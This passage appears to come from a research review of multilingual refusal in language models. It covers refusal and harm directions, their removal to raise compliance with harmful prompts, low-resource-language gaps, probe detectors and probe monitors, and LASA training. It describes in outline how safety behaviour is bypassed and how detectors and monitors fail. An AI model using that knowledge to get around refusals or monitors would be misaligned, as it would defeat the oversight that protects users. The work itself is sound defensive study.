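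Researchers could tell the two faults apart by comparing English and Hindi requests that have the same projection on the harm direction. If the model refuses them equally often, its weaker recognition of harm in Hindi explains the gap. If it still refuses less in Hindi, the link from recognition to refusal is weaker too. They could also run the "Certainly" or "No" test in Hindi, adding the harm direction from English, to check whether the shared direction affects the model's judgement of harm and not just its refusals.

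Aziz and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that the answer differs between models. They trained a small classifier on activations to recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages, and added their harm direction whenever the classifier flagged a request. They then took the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier found it, but the model still didn't refuse |
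|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

These are shares of the remaining failures, and Gemma had far fewer of them than the other two. The classifier uses only ten directions and may miss information that the model has, so its mistakes are not necessarily the model's. Still, recognising harm more accurately would fix most of the remaining failures in Gemma but only a third of those in Qwen.

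A developer should first check whether the model's internal representations distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the language concerned. If they do, the easiest fix may be a separate detector that uses those representations to block harmful requests without relying on the model's own refusal mechanism. Training the model to refuse would require making that mechanism work in every language.

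## Languages the model knows poorly

Wang and colleagues claimed a universal refusal direction only for languages in which models already refuse reliably. Yoruba was the only one of their 14 languages with very little text available, and they warned that their findings might not extend to others like it. Ivanova tested this by repeating their procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models they had used, in three more languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language with about a million native speakers; and Tajik, a close relative of Iranian Persian written in Cyrillic. On a common scale from 0 to 5 for the resources available for language technology, Belarusian is rated 3, the same as Thai, Yoruba is rated 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are rated 1.

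### Refusal directions in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova estimated a refusal direction in each of four languages and removed the directions one at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
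| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Compliance here means any reply, even a useless one, that the WildGuard classifier does not label as a refusal. In Belarusian, the attack success rate was only 16% before any intervention.

Removing the English direction raised compliance by just 10 points in Bashkir and 7 in Tajik, because the model was already answering almost everything. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the change by the largest increase possible:

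Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

Removing the English direction eliminated 81% of refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The Bashkir figure is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81. The model's few refusals in these languages therefore depend largely on the same direction as its refusals in English.

Adding the English direction lowered compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The addition may have been too small, since Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B needed a larger one in low-resource languages. Ivanova reports the effect on harmful prompts only, so we don't know whether the model would also have started refusing harmless ones.

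She concludes that directions estimated from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This fits the Bashkir direction in English, where compliance barely changed. But removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63). That effect is slightly larger than the effect of removing the Belarusian direction in Tajik (Δ = 0.56), which she counts as successful transfer.

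The Tajik direction may contain some of the shared refusal signal, or removing it may just disrupt the model. In Wang and colleagues' control experiment on Llama, removing one of the rejected candidate vectors also cut the refusal rate to 55%. Adding the Tajik direction and checking whether the model then refuses would help distinguish between these explanations, but Ivanova added only the English direction.

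### Too few refusals to learn from

Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 72.2%, whereas removing a refusal direction should raise it. The procedure seems to have selected the wrong vector, possibly because there were too few refusals.

Wang and colleagues' filter drops the harmful prompts that the model tends to answer. From the rest, the procedure needs 128 prompts to estimate the candidate vectors and 32 to choose among them. Aziz and colleagues report that, before filtering, the PolyRefuse dataset has 260 harmful training prompts and 39 validation prompts per language. Ivanova does not report how many remained after filtering. If the model refuses these prompts about as often as it refuses the test prompts, the remaining numbers would be roughly as follows.

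| Language | Refusal rate on test prompts | Prompts left for estimating | Prompts left for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 247 | 37 |
| Belarusian | 75.3% | 196 | 29 |
| Bashkir | 12.1% | 31 | 5 |
| Tajik | 8.0% | 21 | 3 |

Fewer prompts make the estimate noisier. The random error in a difference between two averages is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 128 harmless prompts, going from 128 harmful ones to 21 makes the error about 1.9 times as large. The estimated direction can still be accurate if the difference between the averages is large. For example, if the estimate from 128 harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true direction, the estimate from 21 would still have one of 0.93. The same error would shift the direction much more if the difference were small.

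Choosing the vector is less reliable. The procedure compares well over a hundred candidates from different layers and token positions, and with three to five prompts, one may score best by chance. That would explain why the chosen Bashkir vector has the wrong effect on the test prompts.

Other evidence suggests that small samples are a problem. Aziz and colleagues used a few examples in a low-resource language either to estimate a new direction or to adjust the threshold of the direction from well-resourced languages. The new directions usually detected harm less well, and they improved with more examples. But sample size can't fully explain Ivanova's results, because Tajik probably had fewer prompts than Bashkir and still gave the more effective direction.

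Ivanova suggests that the signal is at a different depth in these languages. At layer 30, from which the English direction was taken, the Bashkir direction has a cosine similarity with English of about −0.01. The similarity peaks at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. This may be a real difference between the languages, but noisy estimates can also produce peaks at odd layers. Removing the filter would help distinguish between these explanations.

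The model also separates harmful from harmless prompts less well in these languages. The silhouette score at layer 30 is 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. In Wang and colleagues' study, Yoruba often scored higher than languages in which the model was much safer. For this model, the score and the refusal rate fall nearly together, so poor separation more plausibly explains part of the drop in refusals.

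### Literal and localised requests in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a responsible model should decline. They compared a literal translation of each request with a version localised by native speakers, to test whether a model misses harm because of the language or because of the local phrasing.

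Some pairs differ very little. In the Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the literal version uses "bandia" for "fake" and the localised one uses "feki", a loanword from English. In other pairs, the meaning may have changed. The localised Hausa version of a question about American Indians appears to ask about people from India who were born in America, and Llama's reply was about India. A bilingual reader would not call those two questions equivalent, so the model's different answers are not a failure of invariance.

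The table gives the retained component for the literal translations, in percent.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and the values for the localised versions are similar. Oppong and colleagues take their results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm across these four languages.

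That inference depends on the harmless prompts, whose source varied by language. The English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of translated sentences, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili prompts from general instruction datasets in those languages. Each harmful-minus-harmless difference therefore reflects differences in topic and style between datasets as well as harm.

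Suppose that harm adds the same vector, of length h, in every language, and that the mismatch between datasets adds another vector, of length s, in a different direction for each language. If all these vectors are perpendicular, the retained component is

h² / (h² + s²).

When s is three times h, this comes to 10%, even though the model represents harm identically in every language. The negative values also suggest a mismatch, since a weak harm signal would bring the retained component close to zero. A value of −7% means that harmful prompts score lower on the English direction than harmless ones, which a difference in topic or style could easily cause.

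PolyRefuse has the opposite bias. Its harmful and harmless prompts are the same in every language, translated from English, so any difference in topic or style between the two English sets appears in every language and makes the refusal directions look more parallel. Wang and colleagues' removal experiments are less affected because they measure how the model's refusals change.

Oppong and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between the differences for literal and localised prompts, and infer that the models represent the two versions as nearly the same concept. But both differences subtract the same harmless average, which makes them similar almost automatically. Suppose the literal and localised averages each lie 10 units along a shared direction from the harmless average, plus 2 units at right angles to that direction and to each other. The cosine similarity of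 the differences is then 100/104, or 0.96. The shared direction could represent harm, but it could equally represent any other difference between Do-Not-Answer and the dataset of harmless prompts.

Oppong and colleagues measured only at layer 16, at the final token of the input, which could also lower the retained component. If Ivanova's findings about depth are right, a single layer would miss some of the agreement between languages.

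The study provides little evidence about behaviour. Oppong and colleagues consider automatic judges unreliable in these languages, so they calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". It averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. They give no figure for English, so we can't tell how much of the low probability is due to models failing to refuse and how much to refusals missing from the list. The two averages are close and give no sign that localised prompts made refusal less likely overall.

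### Where the studies conflict

Ivanova used the same procedure as Wang and colleagues on a model they had also tested, so the studies differ mainly in their languages. Her Belarusian results support universality, but her Bashkir and Tajik results suggest it has limits. The evidence for those limits is weaker than she suggests because the number of refusals was small.

Tajik and Persian are largely mutually intelligible, but Tajik's Cyrillic alphabet may keep the model from using what it learned from Persian text. Ivanova did not test Persian. Comparing the two languages in one model would show how much of the failure in Tajik comes from the script.

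The conflict between Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues has a different source, because both tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili and Amharic. For Qwen, they also measured at adjacent layers, 16 and 15. In Qwen, Oppong and colleagues measured about −1% of the English signal in each language. The direction that Aziz and colleagues derived from ten well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in both languages. Using ten languages instead of one may have given them a better direction, but the difference between the two studies' harmless prompts seems the most likely explanation.

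Ifebi and colleagues used a stricter set of prompts, in which each harmless prompt keeps the length and sentence structure of a harmful one and changes only the harmful phrase. Their probes worked well in Swahili, but in Yoruba and Zulu they fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models. In Guaraní, an Indigenous language of South America, silhouette scores were near or below zero at every layer. Each language had its own probe, so a difference between languages in the direction of the harm signal can't explain these failures. The better results for Yoruba in Aziz and colleagues' study may partly reflect differences in topic between their harmful and harmless prompts.

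The shared refusal direction appears to operate in Swahili, and it controls most of the refusals that Qwen still makes in Bashkir and Tajik. The evidence that models detect harm at all is much weaker for Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní.

### How much understanding is dangerous

A model that doesn't understand a request at all can neither recognise its harm nor help with it. The competence argument holds that the danger is greatest when the model has moderate competence in the language, because it then understands enough to give a usable answer but detects the harm too weakly to refuse.

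Let c measure how well a model understands a language, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives usable answers when c is at least 0.3, scores the harm in a harmful request at 10c, and refuses when that score reaches 5. Below 0.3, its answers to harmful requests are useless. From 0.3 up to 0.5 is the dangerous range, where it gives usable help with them, and from 0.5 upwards it refuses. If usable answers required a c of at least 0.6, there would be no dangerous range, because the model would already refuse at that level.

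The argument therefore holds only if refusing takes more understanding than answering. This is plausible for models with mostly English safety training. All the Swahili text in a model's training data helps it answer in Swahili, but it learns when to refuse mainly from English requests, which activate its representation of harm at full strength.

The evidence for the lower end of the range is good. In Dahir's test, Aya-23-8B gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English because most of its Somali replies were unusable. Oppong and colleagues' native speakers describe similar confusion. Qwen mistook a Twi request for Wolof and apologised in French, and Mistral answered an Amharic request with strings that are not words. We should expect low retained components in such cases, and they don't count against language-invariant refusal, which presupposes that the model understands the request.

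It can be hard to tell whether a model has understood a request. Mistral replied to the localised Swahili request for a buyer of stolen goods by promising to find one and starting a list, whose first item was just "Goods". Oppong and colleagues present this reply in their main text as a case where the model clearly understood and complied, but in a note beside the example they write that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

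There is some evidence that models comply most often with harmful requests in languages with a moderate amount of training text. With plain translations, Ifebi and colleagues found that Aya-Expanse-8B complied with 95% of harmful requests in Swahili, but with only about 35% on average in the five languages with the least text. For Qwen, the figures were 96% and about 55%. If models simply became less safe as training text became scarcer, compliance should have been highest in those five languages. The measured rates there may be too low, however, because a classifier can count it as a refusal when a model apologizes for not understanding.

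Llama doesn't show the same pattern. Its compliance rate was 97% to 100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. But Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, and their coherence check covered only each reply's language, characters and length, so fluent nonsense would pass.

Aziz and colleagues also tested harmless requests and general knowledge. The table gives refusal rates and Global-MMLU accuracy as percentages. Global-MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

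| Model and language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Global-MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 86.2 | 1.0 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6 | 0.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8 | 7.0 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba | 66.6 | 30.4 | 23.0 |

Llama in Swahili seems to fit the dangerous range best. It rarely refuses harmless requests and scores above chance on the knowledge test, yet it refuses well under half of the harmful requests. It is also the only case where Oppong and colleagues found a substantial part of the English signal. Probes can still detect harm in Llama's Swahili activations, so "too little harm" here must mean that the signal is too weak to trigger refusal, not that it is absent.

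Knowledge scores are a poor measure of the understanding that refusal requires. In Swahili, Gemma's knowledge score is close to chance, but it refuses 86% of harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones, so it must understand many of them. Aziz and colleagues did not measure how useful the answers were, so the table can't show at what point answers become usable.

Comparisons between languages are also confounded, because languages with little training text usually have little safety training too. A better test would train one model further on ordinary Yoruba text, with no safety examples, and have native speakers rate its answers to matched harmful and harmless requests at intervals during training. If the competence argument is right, usable answers to harmful requests should first become more common, then decline as the harm signal grows strong enough to trigger refusal. If the problem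 is a lack of safety training in Yoruba, these answers should become more common and stay common. In either case, a developer who improves a model's Yoruba without testing its refusals could make it more dangerous in that language.

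## Detectors that read harm from internal representations

The simplest representation-based defence trains a small classifier on the model's activations and blocks any request the classifier labels harmful, leaving the model unchanged. It doesn't rely on the model's refusals, but it works only if the activations contain usable information about harm, and it will sometimes block harmless requests.

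### OmniGuard

Verma and colleagues built the text version of OmniGuard on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To choose a layer, they took N English sentences and their translations into another language and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each sentence. If eᵢ is the result for English sentence i and lᵢ the result for its translation, the U-Score of a layer is

U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

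For example, a layer scores only 0.05 if translations have a similarity of 0.90 and unrelated sentences 0.85, but 0.4 if those similarities are 0.7 and 0.3. The team computed the score for 53 natural languages and 20 "cipher languages", which are English text in an encoding such as base64 or a shifted alphabet. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for the natural languages and was much lower for the ciphers.

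The classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers. The team took 2,800 English prompts from the Aegis safety dataset, half of them harmful, and translated them into the other 72 languages. They trained the classifier on 37 of the 73 languages, of which 29 are natural languages and 8 are ciphers. The training languages included Swahili, Bengali, Telugu, Javanese and Maori, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on English alone is enough. The 24 natural languages left out include Zulu, Amharic and Lao, but also Croatian and Serbian, which are very close to Bosnian, a training language.

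OmniGuard's average accuracy was 86.22% on the natural languages and 73.06% on the ciphers. The baselines were guard models, which are separate language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives percentages for OmniGuard and three of these baselines.

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
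| AegisGuard (Defensive) | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |

PolyGuard, trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, does better than OmniGuard in high-resource languages. But its accuracy falls by 15 points in low-resource languages, while OmniGuard's falls by less than 3. After Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard on the same 37 languages as OmniGuard, it reached 75.1% on the languages left out of training, which included ciphers, compared with 81.9% for OmniGuard.

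On four toxicity datasets, a classifier trained on layer 57 averaged 73.4%, compared with 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer. This supports reading harm from the layer where representations of different languages are most alike, but a comparison of four layers can't show whether layer 57 did best because of its high U-Score or because it is roughly two-thirds of the way through the model.

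Verma and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that a detector flags, and most of their benchmarks can't be used to measure it. A baseline classifier that flags almost nothing scored at most 0.22% on nine of the 13 benchmarks, so those nine must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. A detector that flagged everything would score close to 100% on them, which may explain how AegisGuard scores higher on ciphers than on low-resource languages.

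The same baseline scored about 50% on Jigsaw, an English toxicity collection translated into all 73 languages, so about half of those texts are harmless. OmniGuard's accuracy there was 76.7%. On an evenly split set, the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to twice the error rate, so here they total about 47%. If OmniGuard missed 12% of the toxic texts, as it did with harmful prompts in the other translated benchmarks, it would have flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. Toxic comments differ from harmful requests, so it may have missed more, in which case its false-positive rate would be lower. PolyGuard was slightly more accurate than OmniGuard on all four datasets that include harmless text.

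OmniGuard often did well even in languages where Llama was close to chance at telling positive from negative film reviews. The classifier may detect harm even when the model understands very little of the text, or it may flag text that the model can't understand. Benchmarks made up of harmful prompts don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Imposing invariance by training

OmniGuard uses the invariance already present in an existing model and adds more by training its classifier on 37 languages. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, rely on training alone. Their detector, MLJailDe, encodes the prompt text with its own small encoder, DeBERTa, and does not use the activations of the model it protects, so it can protect a closed model but is not a representation-based defence in the sense used so far.

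The team started with 270 jailbreak prompts and 270 harmless ones in English. A language model wrote three translations of each prompt into ten languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili, then translated them back to check their accuracy. They kept a translated jailbreak only if it still drew a harmful response from a model. Including the English originals, this left 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts.

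The encoder turns prompt i into a vector zᵢ of length 1. Part of the training minimises

Lᵢ = −average over p of log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ],

where p runs over the other prompts in the batch with the same label, k runs over all the other prompts in the batch, and τ is 0.1. The loss falls as a prompt moves closer to others with its label and away from the rest. Because each batch mixes languages, this pulls a Tamil jailbreak towards a Swahili one. It does so whether or not they ask for the same thing, so what the encoder learns to represent is the label "jailbreak" more than the intention behind a particular request.

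For testing, the team translated 30 new jailbreaks and 30 new harmless prompts into the ten languages. Including the English versions, this gave 330 prompts of each kind. The reported precision and recall correspond to the counts below.

| Detector | Jailbreaks flagged (of 330) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 330) |
|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe | 321 | 1 |
| MLJailDe, English training only | 35 | 1 |
| GPT-5, asked whether the prompt is safe | 329 | 30 |
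| JBShield | 190 | 230 |

The first row is the best of five runs. On average, MLJailDe flagged about 2% of the harmless prompts. When trained only on English, it flagged 35 jailbreaks. If those included all 30 English ones, it caught only 5 of the 300 in other languages. The invariance clearly comes from the translated training data. The same encoder, trained on that data without the special loss, did almost as well.

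JBShield is the only one of these detectors that reads a protected model's activations, which it checks for directions that represent toxicity and jailbreaking. It flagged harmless prompts more often than jailbreaks, so access to internal states does not guarantee a good multilingual detector.

MLJailDe also worked on languages left out of training. When Jiang and colleagues excluded one language at a time, it caught at least 28 of the 30 jailbreaks in nine of the ten languages, with no false alarms. In Burmese it caught 25 and flagged 2 harmless prompts.

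These results may depend on the format of jailbreaks, which are often long, elaborate instructions to play a role or ignore rules. A detector could recognise that format in any language without identifying what the user is asking for. In the team's speed test, prompts averaged 1,526 tokens, but the encoder processes at most 512, so it may not process the request at all. Testing the detector on harmless role-play prompts of similar length would show how much it relies on format.

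### Whether probes detect harm or wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise this objection more generally, arguing that probes trained to detect harmful requests learn surface patterns. They tested this mainly in English, on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

Their probes separated a set of harmful requests from a set of ordinary instructions with over 98% accuracy. But probes trained on one harmful dataset and tested on another detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests. Classifiers that only count words and short phrases also exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the original dataset pairs, so high scores on those pairs don't require information about meaning.

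The main experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a probe on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another.
2. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of the harmful requests and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful.
3. They had GPT-4o reword the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful dataset. The probes then classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

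The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the requests in the harmful dataset. They also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. Probes on middle layers did about as badly on new datasets as those on the last layer, which is a problem for any defence that relies on the middle layers.

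When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they report this test only for the original datasets, where counting words also works well, not for the bread-style requests.

The training data limits the conclusion because the harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets, as in the study by Oppong and colleagues. A probe could therefore succeed by learning the difference in style. OmniGuard's harmful and harmless examples both come from Aegis, which removes that shortcut. OmniGuard detected 87% to 90% of the harmful prompts in five other translated datasets, far more than the probes in *False Sense of Security* detected in new data, though it may also have raised many false alarms.

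OmniGuard also performs poorly on unfamiliar formats. When Verma and colleagues trained it only on English and tested it on harmful requests hidden in Python code, its accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance. With fewer than five examples of the new format, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

### Whether success across translations answers the objection

A harm probe that transfers to other languages isn't just matching English words, but it may still be detecting something other than harm. A classifier that looks for the English word "kill" won't find it in Swahili. But if a model's middle layers represent "kill" and the Swahili "kuua" in the same way, a probe that responds to the concept of killing will transfer perfectly, and will flag a question about how to kill a Python process in both languages. Translation also preserves a request's topic, its approximate length and whether it is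 a command, so a probe that uses any of these can transfer without detecting harm.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this by training probes on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and applying them unchanged to nine other languages. In the easy condition, the probe had to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions. In the hard condition, they used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. (The paper once describes the harmful requests as safe, evidently by mistake.) The table gives the AUC for six of the ten languages.

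| Language | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe seems to work in every language in the easy condition, but in the hard condition it still works in French and is close to chance in Amharic. Results were similar for Aya-Expanse-8B. Balani and Panda argue that this undermines Aziz and colleagues' view that missed refusals come mainly from badly placed thresholds, because that view relies on harmless prompts of the easy kind.

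Bad translation doesn't fully explain the drop in AUC. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and scored their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. The drop tended to be larger in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. But it uses more tokens for Hindi than for Amharic, and the AUC fell far less in Hindi. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

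Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. First, the probe was trained on the English version of every prompt whose translation it later classified. With 450 prompts and 3,584 numbers per activation, a linear probe can memorise individual prompts. It may score well in French partly because a French prompt's activation is close to that of its English original, whose label the probe has already learned. Researchers could avoid this by testing on prompts, as well as languages, that were not used in training. Second, the hard condition used layer 23 of 28 and the easy one layer 13, because those layers worked best in English. The later layer may be less shared across languages. Running the hard test at layer 13 too would show how much of the drop comes from the difference in layers.

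Even so, the results agree with those of Ifebi and colleagues, whose matched prompts also exposed weaknesses in Yoruba and Zulu. Their probes trained in Swahili had an AUC of at least 0.85 for Swahili, somewhat higher than the 0.79 that Balani and Panda got with an English probe. The two studies used different prompts, but we would expect this gap if some of the information about harm in Swahili lies outside the English direction.

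Oppong and colleagues likewise found that English-trained probes transfer unevenly. The probes often assigned Twi and Hausa requests a low probability of harm. In Qwen and Mistral, they sometimes assigned Amharic requests a higher one, but it didn't track the similarity between the Amharic and English harm directions. A probe can therefore respond strongly to a language for reasons unrelated to the shared direction.

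Their localised requests also address the worry that translated benchmarks keep the phrasing of the source. Localisation barely changed the retained component, but that component was already small in most of these languages, and the requests still came from an English dataset. A benchmark that native speakers write from scratch could include harms that no English dataset covers.

### Probes as monitors

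According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), developers increasingly use activation probes to monitor AI agents as they work, and some already run them in production. Probes in production face attacks that are missing from their training data. Researchers simulate this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which they train a probe on all but one of their datasets and test it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* proposed the method for linear probes, using 18 datasets. David and Fomin cite an earlier finding by Fomin that AUC is 8 to 16 points lower on this test than on new examples from the training datasets.

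To narrow this gap, they added a short instruction after the user's request, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They recorded the activation at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the reply. Over nine datasets with malicious prompts, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already accurate. Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, helped about as much. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean didn't help with Llama.

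David and Fomin see this as a partial answer to the surface-pattern objection, because the "A or B" instruction contains no words associated with attacks. But this shows only that the improvement doesn't come from the instruction's wording. The probe could still respond to trigger words in the request, and David and Fomin don't claim that it detects actual harm.

They report their results by model and dataset, not by language. The method would be easy to try on Swahili requests, with the added instruction in English. If a model can judge whether a Swahili request is harmful when asked, the instruction might let the probe detect that judgement.

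### Equal accuracy and unequal treatment

This illustrative example uses invented numbers. A developer tests a detector on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of two languages:

| Language | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 4% | 90% |
| Swahili | 96% | 16% | 90% |

The developer reports 90% accuracy in both languages. In use, only one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of every 100,000 requests, the detector blocks 84 harmful and about 4,000 harmless ones in English, and 96 harmful and about 16,000 harmless ones in Swahili. A person who asks 25 ordinary questions a week has about one blocked in English and four in Swahili. Swahili speakers are better protected from the few people with bad intentions, but their assistant is much less useful.

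In this example, the developer can correct the difference. If the scores for each kind of request follow bell curves of equal width, the detector separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in both languages, and the Swahili scores are only higher overall. Raising the Swahili threshold until the detector blocks 4% of harmless requests would also lower the share of harmful requests it blocks to 84%. To set that threshold, the developer needs harmless requests from real Swahili speakers, because requests translated from English may score differently.

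Changing the threshold can't separate harmful from harmless requests where their scores overlap. Under the same bell-curve assumption, Balani and Panda's hard-condition AUCs imply that a detector that flagged only 1% of the harmless look-alikes would catch about 94% of harmful requests in English, 87% in French, 41% in Hindi, 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic. Most ordinary requests look nothing like harmful ones, so a real system could catch more with the same number of false alarms. But a developer who insisted on catching 90% of harmful requests in Amharic would have to block most of the harmless ones that sound dangerous, including questions about poisoning or self-defence from people who need an answer.

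## Training refusal at the shared layers

A detector can block harmful requests, but the model still complies with any request the detector misses. Developers could instead train the model to refuse based on what its shared layers represent. LASA, a method from Yang and colleagues, is the most direct test of this idea, because they trained with it only in English, Chinese and Korean and tested the result in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese.

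### How LASA chooses a layer

To find the semantic bottleneck, Yang and colleagues ran translated requests through the model and grouped the activations at each layer in two ways. One grouping puts all translations of a request together, and the other puts all requests in a language together. They rated both with the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), which Wang and colleagues had used to compare harmful and harmless prompts. Here a is an activation's average distance from the rest of its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The bottleneck is the layer with the largest value of

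(average score when grouped by request) − (average score when grouped by language).

Suppose that at some layer the English and Swahili versions of a request about bombs lie at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the two versions of a request about forged cheques lie at (4, 0) and (4, 1). Grouping the activations by request gives each one a = 1 and b ≈ 4.06, for a score of 0.75. Grouping them by language gives a = 4 and b ≈ 2.56, for a score of −0.36. The first score minus the second is 1.11. At a layer where the languages were 4 units apart and the requests 1 unit apart, the difference would be −1.11.

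The bottleneck is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the seven models Yang and colleagues compared, it lies 44% to 68% of the way through the network. They translated with GPT-4o, and switching to Google Translate or to NLLB, Meta's open translation model, hardly changed the result.

This criterion does not measure whether a request is harmful. A layer could group the translations of each request tightly and still place a question about treating poisoning very close to one about poisoning someone. The rest of the method therefore has to test whether the bottleneck is also a good place to detect harm.

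### From detection to refusal

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train a small network on the bottleneck activations. It outputs a number z, and σ(z) is its estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. Its loss is

−[ s log σ(z) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(z)) ],

where s is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one.

In the third stage, they train the model to take z into account. They use KTO, a form of preference training similar to DPO, except that it labels each response as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two responses. Training raises the quantity

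log [ π(y | x, z) / π₀(y | x, z) ]

for desirable responses y and lowers it for undesirable ones. As before, π is the model in training and π₀ the model before training. Without z, this would be ordinary input-level training.

In practice the model receives z as words. When the small network classifies a request as harmful, the system adds a short English note telling the model that it has detected a harmful query and should refuse in the user's language. When the network classifies the request as harmless, the system adds nothing.

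With LASA, the model only has to follow an English note, rather than connect the harm in a Swahili request to a refusal by itself. LASA is therefore a better test of whether harm can be detected from shared meaning than of whether the model's own detection of harm leads to refusal. The note is a practical advantage if, as Kompella and Mahajan suspect, refusal fails in some languages because of late, language-specific processing.

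LASA's third stage may not be necessary. When Yang and colleagues replaced KTO with supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, another preference method, the average attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 2.8% and 4.0% in Llama and between 3.2% and 4.1% in Qwen. An untrained model given the same note might do about as well, as might a detector that sent a fixed refusal in the user's language. Testing both would show how much of LASA's benefit comes from training the model.

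### Results in Swahili and Bengali

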